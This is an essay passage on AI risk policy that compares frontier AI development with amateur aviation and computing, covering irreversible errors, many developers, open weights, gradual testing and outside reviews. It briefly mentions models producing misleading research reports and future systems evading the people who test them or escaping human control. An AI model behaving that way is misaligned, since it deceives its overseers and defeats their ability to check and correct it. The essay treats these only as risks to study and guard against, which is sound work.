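The aircraft industry survived crashes like the Comet's and could use what investigators learned from them. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone cause a very severe epidemic, might leave no chance to apply the lessons.

When one such error can harm everyone, having many experimenters is a danger. Suppose that each developer independently runs a 1 percent risk of an irreversible disaster every year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is nearly 10 percent with ten developers and 63 percent with a hundred. The same arithmetic gave a hobbyist with a hundred cheap trials a good chance of success. Many attempts were an advantage in that case because one success could benefit everyone and failures were small.

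The calculation applies only to systems capable of such harm. Someone training a 124-million-parameter model adds almost nothing to the risk, and a thousand contestants would add little more. Open weights complicate this because a developer cannot withdraw a released model if a later discovery makes it dangerous.

People have sometimes been able to check for a possible irreversible error before acting. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. They could do this because, as Martin and Halina emphasise, most of the physics was already well understood. Martin and Halina add that nobody has a comparable understanding of intelligence. AI developers therefore rely much more on tests.

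Defenders of trial and error can reply that developers can test a series of models, each a little more capable than the last, and stop if something goes wrong, much as amateur aircraft builders must make their first flights away from crowded areas. Outside reviews can be part of this process. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But the review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the developer and the reviewer could disagree even about whether that threshold had been crossed.

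Gradual testing helps only if weaker models fail in ways that reveal how stronger ones will fail. Fusor hobbyists could not meet this condition. Some dangers will probably appear in mild form first, as misleading research reports already have. Others may appear only once a system can evade the people testing it, and a long series of successful tests on weaker systems would not rule them out.

### Forecasts, mechanisms and policy arguments

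These histories are weakest as forecasts of how transformative AI will develop. Two successful technologies cannot show how often amateurs succeed, and neither airplanes nor personal computers could research their own successors. The histories are more useful for narrower forecasts. A reader called Vivek S, replying to AgentMa, accepts that older technologies are a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but doubts that they can show whether AI will automate all human thinking or how likely people are to lose power to it. That distinction is sensible, though even forecasts of adoption would become less reliable if AI itself started to do the reorganising that adoption requires.

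The histories are much more useful as a source of causal mechanisms. For example, cheap, repeated trials helped the Wrights learn control, and anyone can check what a trial costs in a given area of AI research. By this standard, amateurs have a good chance of improving small-scale training methods and applications like OpenClaw, but very little chance of training a frontier model. This prediction is based on current prices and test results, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling the airplane in other ways. It would change if, for instance, the best new methods worked only in very large models.

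Someone who argues that governments should permit open weights because amateurs advanced flight also has to show that the benefits of open weights exceed the harm, including harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Martin and Halina warn that famous historical examples make a proposal more persuasive whether or not it has merit. They were criticising calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, but the story of the Wright brothers can have the same effect. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison, because it grew piecemeal, began in the private sector and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

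A more limited policy argument still holds. The rules for homebuilt aircraft rest on the principle that people may accept risks for themselves but not impose them on others. AI rules based on the same principle would leave speedrun contestants alone, since a failed run wastes only their own time and money, but would require much stronger evidence of safety before anyone published a model that could help cause an epidemic.
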